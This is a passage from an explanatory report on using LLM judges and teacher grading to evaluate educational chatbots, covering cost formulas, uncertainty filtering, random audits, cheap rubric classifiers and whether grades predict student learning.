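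The limit applies to any judge that agrees with people no more often than a judge that passes every response would. Clarity pass rates are often above 90 percent, so the limit can apply even to a judge that agrees with teachers 90 percent of the time.

The theorem assumes that grades are pass or fail, that the human-graded responses are a random sample and that the estimate has to be unbiased. It doesn't cover the judge in the example, whose 93 percent agreement is slightly above the chatbot's pass rate of 92 percent. The saving can still be small, though, because a more general version of the theorem limits the gain to a factor of 2/ε, where ε is the number of errors the judge makes for each failure by the chatbot. Here the judge makes 7 errors for every 8 failures, so the limit is a factor of 2.3, and the actual gain is a factor of 1.24.

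In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain exceeded two only when strong models judged much weaker ones, with one slight exception when the judge's probabilities were used instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts. Using probabilities improved every result. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the chatbot, not in absolute terms. A judge may well do better if it is new and grades an older or cheaper chatbot, or if its task is much easier than the chatbot's, such as comparing the words in a response with a list of terms the class has learned. Predicting whether a student would understand the response is probably not that much easier than writing it.

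### Splitting a budget

So far the judge's grades have been free. If they are not, the evaluator has to decide how many responses the judge should grade and what share of those the teachers should grade as well. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for unweighted prediction-powered inference:

share = √[(c<sub>J</sub> / c<sub>H</sub>) × D / (V − D)]

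c<sub>J</sub> and c<sub>H</sub> are the costs of a judge's grade and a human grade. D is the average squared difference between the two grades, which for pass-or-fail marks is just the share of responses on which they disagree. V is the variance of the human grades. If D is close to V or above it, the rule is to have people grade everything.

Suppose Fable 5.2 costs $0.056 per response, teachers cost $2.10, and the judge disagrees with the teachers' settled grade on only 3 percent of responses, which would be exceptionally good for clarity. With a pass rate of 92 percent, V = 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, and

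share = √[(0.056 / 2.10) × 0.03 / (0.0736 − 0.03)] = 0.14

The judge grades every response at $0.056 each, and teachers grade 14 percent of them at $2.10 each, so the average cost is about $0.34 per response. With $2,000, the judge can grade about 5,870 responses and the teachers about 800 of them, for a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. Spending all $2,000 on teachers would pay for 952 grades, with a margin of 1.7 points. Reaching 1.3 points with teachers alone would cost about $3,400.

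The judge therefore saves $1,400, but the formula leaves out the $2,260 setup cost calculated above, which covers prompt development, the calibration and test sets, and one recheck. The judge would save money overall only if the evaluator had already set it up or planned to use it more than once.

A less accurate judge may not be worth even the cost of its tokens. If it disagrees with the teachers on 7 percent of responses, as in the earlier example, then under the formula the teachers grade 72 percent of the responses the judge grades. The evaluator would do slightly better spending the $2,000 on teachers alone. Before using the formula, the evaluator needs to run a small pilot to estimate D, since nobody knows in advance how often the judge and the teachers will disagree.

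### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The methods above estimate a chatbot's average grade. An evaluator who wants the right grade for each response, perhaps to find and fix the bad ones, can have the LLM judge grade every response and teachers review those it grades with low confidence.

Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, tested this on 300 questions about Vietnamese news. An LLM judge compared each of a chatbot's answers with a reference answer in several steps and stated its confidence in each step, from 0 to 1. A program multiplied these figures together and flagged the answer for human review if the product fell below a threshold. With up to five steps and a threshold of 0.4, the results depended heavily on the judge:

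| Judge | Answers flagged | Judge's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Under 30% | Over 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | About 60% |

The GPT-4o mini filter would save a lot of work. The Gemini filter caught about 60 percent of the errors, which is not much better than the roughly 45 percent that people would catch by reviewing 45 percent of the answers at random. Both judges are from 2024, and newer models' confidence may be a better guide to when they are wrong, but the threshold still has to be tested for each judge. Dang and colleagues expect the method to work less well on open-ended tasks, where the judge may have low confidence in so many responses that people have to review most of them.

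Even a good filter misses errors among the judge's high-confidence grades. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and gets 30 percent wrong among 2,000 low-confidence grades and 3 percent wrong among the other 8,000. Teachers who review the 2,000 will correct 600 errors. Another 240 will remain, and because nobody checks the high-confidence grades, the evaluator can't tell whether they contain 240 errors or 2,000.

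These errors may also bias the final pass rate. If the judge's confident errors are mostly passes for polished responses that students can't follow, the rate will be too high even after the review. A second model can't be relied on to catch these errors, because LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. On essays by English learners, Jev's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

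The evaluator can instead have teachers review all 2,000 uncertain responses and a random 200 of the confident ones. If the teachers find 6 errors among the 200, each represents 40 responses, so the estimate is 240 errors among all the confident responses, with a plausible range of about 110 to 510. In a more exact version of this plan, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance that a person grades a response should rise with the judge's expected error on it but never be zero. Dividing each human correction by that chance keeps the estimated average unbiased.

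### Random audits

Audits are even more important when the judge rarely gives a failing grade. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the correction formula can't recover the true failure rate, because the result is the same whether the chatbot never fails or the judge misses every failure. Telling these cases apart requires independent human grades.

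If teachers audit 300 randomly chosen responses that the judge passed and find no failures, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the judge's passes are wrong. This costs $630 at $2.10 per response. Knowing that the judge passed a response can influence a teacher's grade, so the evaluator should hide the judge's grades and mix in some responses that it failed. A smaller audit every month would also help detect changes in the judge or the chatbot.

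### Dividing the work by criterion

The evaluator can also have the LLM judge check vocabulary and other features of the text, and have teachers grade only local relevance. This fits the evidence from places where LLM judges had too little information about local life.

It also reduces the work. If grading local relevance alone takes one minute instead of three, the cost falls from $2.10 to $0.70 per response. If 40 percent of 50,000 responses contain an example, and the judge can pick them out, teachers have 20,000 responses to grade, at a cost of $14,000. To estimate an overall pass rate, they could grade a random 700 of these for $490. Teachers should also check some of the responses in which the judge found no example, in case it missed any.

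The judge can still grade inaccurately when the work is divided this way. An evaluator who uses teachers only for local relevance saves money by leaving clarity to the judge, but would not notice if a new version of the judge began to pass explanations that Grade 5 students cannot follow. Some of the random audits should therefore also cover the criteria that the judge grades.

### Cheaper rubric judges

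Judges themselves are also getting cheaper. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three low-priced language models on about 5,000 verdicts for which human grades were available. Jev charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. The third column applies the measured prices to 50,000 responses with four criteria each:

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Cost for 50,000 responses |
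|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.013 | $3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | $168 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | $822 |

Jev was also about 30 times as fast as Luna and Gemini. In 27 comparisons with the language models, it was significantly more accurate in four, significantly less accurate in four, and within five percentage points of their accuracy in eight. The other 11 comparisons were inconclusive. The results support using Jev in many cases but don't show that it is generally as accurate as the language models.

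Jev did best on pass-or-fail checks. It was right 81 percent of the time when deciding whether students' chemistry answers contained specific points, compared with 76 to 79 percent for the language models. On the five-point scales for English learners' essays, it matched the human grade only 13 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Gemini. Human raters matched one another 51 percent of the time. Perplexity's Decider, a similar and even cheaper classifier that the researchers added in October, scored 47 to 51 percent on the essays, so Jev's low cost does not explain its poor result.

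Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated having Jev grade everything and pass its uncertain cases to a language model. This matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets of verdicts. When the second judge was one of the low-priced models, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. More expensive models didn't help much either.

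Jev's verdicts come without reasons. But when the checks are simple and the verdicts agree with the teachers' on a test set, using Jev instead of Gemini saves about $820 on 50,000 responses, enough to pay teachers to grade another 390.

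## Whether either kind of grade predicts learning

An LLM judge that matched teachers on every response would save an evaluator money, but it would only reproduce the teachers' opinion of the teaching, which doesn't measure whether students learn. Suppose a chatbot gives the plain response to the loan problem. The teachers and the judge all pass it for clarity, and the student follows every step. A week later she can't work out the interest on a different loan, because she never did the calculation herself.

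Partial agreement guarantees even less. If a judge's grades have a correlation of a with teachers' grades, and teachers' grades have a correlation of b with how much students learn, then the judge's correlation with learning can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a judge's grades correlate with teachers' grades at a = 0.8, and teachers' grades correlate with learning at b = 0.3, the correlation between the judge's grades and learning could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. A judge that agrees well with teachers could therefore still favour the chatbots that teach worse. If a = 1, the judge's correlation with learning is exactly b, which may be zero.

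Few studies measure learning directly. Most use something easier to observe:

| Outcome | For the student with the loan problem | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | She presses "like" | She may like being spared the work |
| **Uptake** | She takes the step the chatbot suggests | She may be copying |
| **Later performance** | She solves another loan problem | She may have known how already |
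| **Learning gain** | She does better on an unaided test than she did before | She may have learned it in class |

Even a learning gain counts in the chatbot's favour only if similar students who used something else gained less.

### Teachers' ratings and students' likes

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of expert ratings with student approval. In a university course for learners of English, 1,899 students submitted 20,255 essay drafts, and three systems commented on their language errors. Two systems used GPT-4o to write the comments, and the third filled in templates. Students could like or dislike each comment, and four experienced teachers rated 581 of the comments.

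The teachers' agreement (alpha) was between 0.61 and 0.70 on whether the correction was valid, whether the comment was factually correct and whether it explained the error. It was 0.45 for overall quality and 0.40 or less on the other six criteria. It was only 0.04 on whether the student could understand the comment, the criterion closest to clarity. This is partly because the teachers passed at least 90 percent of comments on that criterion, and alpha tends to be low when most ratings are the same. But alpha also ranged from −0.18 for elementary learners to 0.39 for upper-intermediate ones, so teachers may agree least about what the weakest students can understand.

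Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to comments that students disliked. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625), and neither was any link between likes and the yes-or-no criteria. Coyne and colleagues infer that teachers and students were judging fundamentally different things. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only 45 disliked comments in the whole course, since the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

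The ratings of the template system are better evidence that teachers and students differed. Among the comments that students had viewed or rated, teachers gave the template comments an average of 3.46 and the GPT-4o comments about 4.5, mainly because most template comments didn't explain the error. Students liked 90 percent of the template comments they rated, compared with 95 and 93 percent for the other two systems, so a developer who relied on likes would hardly have noticed the missing explanations.

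Likes also came from a small minority. Only 259 students ever pressed either button, and about half the students never opened the feedback. The course had no tests before and after, so the study can't show whether the teachers' ratings or the students' likes better predicted learning.

### Whether students use the feedback

Uptake is harder to fake than a like because the student has to act on the feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. A GPT-4 tutor wrote feedback whenever a student's code failed a test. One version of the tutor ran in 2024, and another, which first looked for likely misconceptions, ran in 2025.

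GPT-4.1 graded each message on the eight qualities from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*. It then checked the student's next submission against each sentence of the message and judged whether the student had used it and, if so, whether correctly. The ranges below cover five assignments.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that identify the mistake | 94% | 98% |
| Messages that don't reveal the answer | 94% | 99.7% |
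| Messages that make the next step clear | 89% | 88% |
| Share of feedback students used | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Share of used feedback they applied correctly | 26–60% | 52–56% |

The two tutors' grades differed by only a few points, while use of their feedback differed by 9 to 21 points on each assignment. The tutor may not explain all of the difference in use, because the two versions taught different students in different years.

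Within each version, students used a larger share of the messages that met the criteria than of those that didn't, but they were hardly more likely to apply them correctly. The clearest exception was for messages that failed a criterion by revealing the answer. When the 2025 tutor did this, students correctly applied 79 percent of the messages they used, compared with 53 percent when it didn't, a difference Niousha and colleagues attribute to copying. A developer who tuned a tutor only for correct use would end up with one that gives away answers.

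The same model graded the feedback and decided whether students had used it, which may explain some of the link between grades and use. On 20 interactions, the model's kappa with two people was 0.65 and 0.44 for the teaching qualities, and higher for use and correct use. Students could also see which tests had failed, so an edit that matched the feedback may not have come from it.

The paper also reports that uptake was more strongly associated with students' ratings of helpfulness than the grades were. Both uptake measures were significant predictors of the ratings, but when the grades were used alone, only the grade for guidance was significant. Neither set of measures predicted the ratings well. The pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than one without predictors, was 0.0047 for uptake and 0.0048 for the grades.

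### Cooperative students in benchmarks

A grade may also fail to predict uptake because the students in the graded dialogues are unusually cooperative. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score more than 9,000 chats on how much the tutor guided the student instead of telling, and how far the student went along with the guidance.

| Source of the chats | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to 1) | Rank correlation |
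|---|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Three chatbots in real use, told to scaffold | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Two chatbots in real use, not told to | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.31 |

The correlation for the benchmarks is near zero partly because nearly all the students in them cooperate. Many of these students are simulated by language models. Real students often ignored the tutor's question and asked for what they wanted, which carries no social penalty when the tutor is a machine. A chatbot with excellent grades on benchmark dialogues may therefore have far fewer chances in a school to teach in the way that earned those grades.

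Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the tutor isn't always bad for learning. In the loan problem, for example, the chatbot might ask how many hundreds there are in 50,000, and the student might reply that she knows that but doesn't understand "a year". Her uptake is low, but she has identified what she needs explained. Another student could have high uptake because she answers every question, yet remember nothing.

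### A judge's score and exercises

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, come closer to measuring later performance. They studied 656 conversations between 359 Dutch high-school students and an AI tutor. GPT-5-mini checked each conversation for 14 features, which a formula combined into a score from 0 to 1. Conversations that led to exercises the same day had an average score of 0.599, compared with 0.560 for the rest (p = 0.037).

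The judge's score was positively associated with something students did afterwards, but the tutor's teaching may not explain the association. Some of the 14 features, such as showing understanding, describe the student. In simulations, conversations with motivated students averaged 0.733 and those with unmotivated students 0.544. A motivated student could raise the score and then do the exercises whatever the tutor said. The tutor's standard instructions also included offering a practice button once the student showed understanding, which would produce the same association.

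Chang and colleagues compared exercise accuracy between each student's higher-scoring and lower-scoring sessions. Accuracy was 76 percent for the higher-scoring sessions and 70 percent for the lower-scoring ones, but with a sample of 56 the difference was not significant (p = 0.281). Many students skipped the exercises, so the researchers couldn't measure how much anyone had learned.

### Studies that compare tutors

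Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026), one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and the researchers consider the evidence base for AI tutors lacking. Speed, accuracy and feedback quality are judgments about the teaching, and "less effective" is a finding about learning only if it is based on tests of the students. The headline alone therefore shouldn't count as evidence of smaller learning gains.

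A University of Cambridge experiment, reported the same week, did measure how well students solved problems. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Xinhua news story, describes how researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a search engine. Students with a human tutor solved the most problems, while those with the AI tutor reported more effort than those with a human tutor. Students solved the problems during the session, so the results don't show what they retained.

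Students' scores can differ greatly with and without supervision. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a preprint on mathematics placement tests before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students did better on unsupervised word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, but their supervised scores on word problems fell from about 80 to 60 percent.

A trial on the British mathematics platform Eedi randomly assigned 165 students to a human tutor, the AI tutor LearnLM or prewritten hints, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Success rates on later, harder topics were 61, 66 and 56 percent respectively. Supervising tutors thought well of LearnLM's teaching, approving 76 percent of its messages with little or no editing. But one approval rate for one chatbot can't show that better-graded responses teach more, which would require comparing responses with different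 grades.

Recommended teaching methods don't always improve learning. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, asks questions instead of giving answers, as most tutoring rubrics recommend. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a large study in which access to Khanmigo did not improve mathematics performance beyond practice on Khan Academy alone.

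### A study that would link grades to gains

To find out whether grades predict learning, a researcher would need to grade the responses first, assign students to chatbots at random and test them later:

1. Collect responses from about a dozen chatbots in a pilot with real students, because benchmark students are too cooperative.
2. Have teachers and an LLM judge grade the responses on each criterion without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and lock the grades away.
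3. Give new students a pretest and assign each at random to one of the chatbots or to ordinary exercises.
4. Several weeks later, test everyone without help, including students who never opened the chatbot.
5. Compare each chatbot's average grade with its students' average gain, separately for each criterion and each kind of grader.

Grading first matters because a teacher who knows which chatbot's students did well will probably find its explanations clearer.

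Much of the data needed to test whether grades predict learning already exists. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to different AI tutors and measured their gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, with a plausible difference of no more than about four percentage points. Blind grading of those tutors' dialogues would supply most of the rest. School trials of the necessary size are also feasible. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* is a planned follow-up to the Eedi trial that would randomise 1,200 students and use an independent standardised test.

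A study that compares chatbots' grades with their students' learning gains needs many chatbots as well as many students. With 12 chatbots, the correlation between grades and gains has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and with four it has to exceed 0.95. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two chatbots, the study needs about 390 students per chatbot. A pretest that correlates at 0.7 with the final test cuts this to about 200. Assigning whole classes to chatbots, instead of individual students, would raise the number again.

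A positive correlation wouldn't show that clarity itself helps students learn, because a more capable model may be both clearer and more often correct, and the correctness may be what helps. To test clarity separately, a researcher could use two versions of one chatbot, one instructed to write like the plain response to the loan problem and the other like the dense one. A teacher would correct any errors in either. About 400 students would be enough. If the plain version gets much higher clarity grades but its students do no better on the later test, the grades measure something that made little difference to learning in that course.
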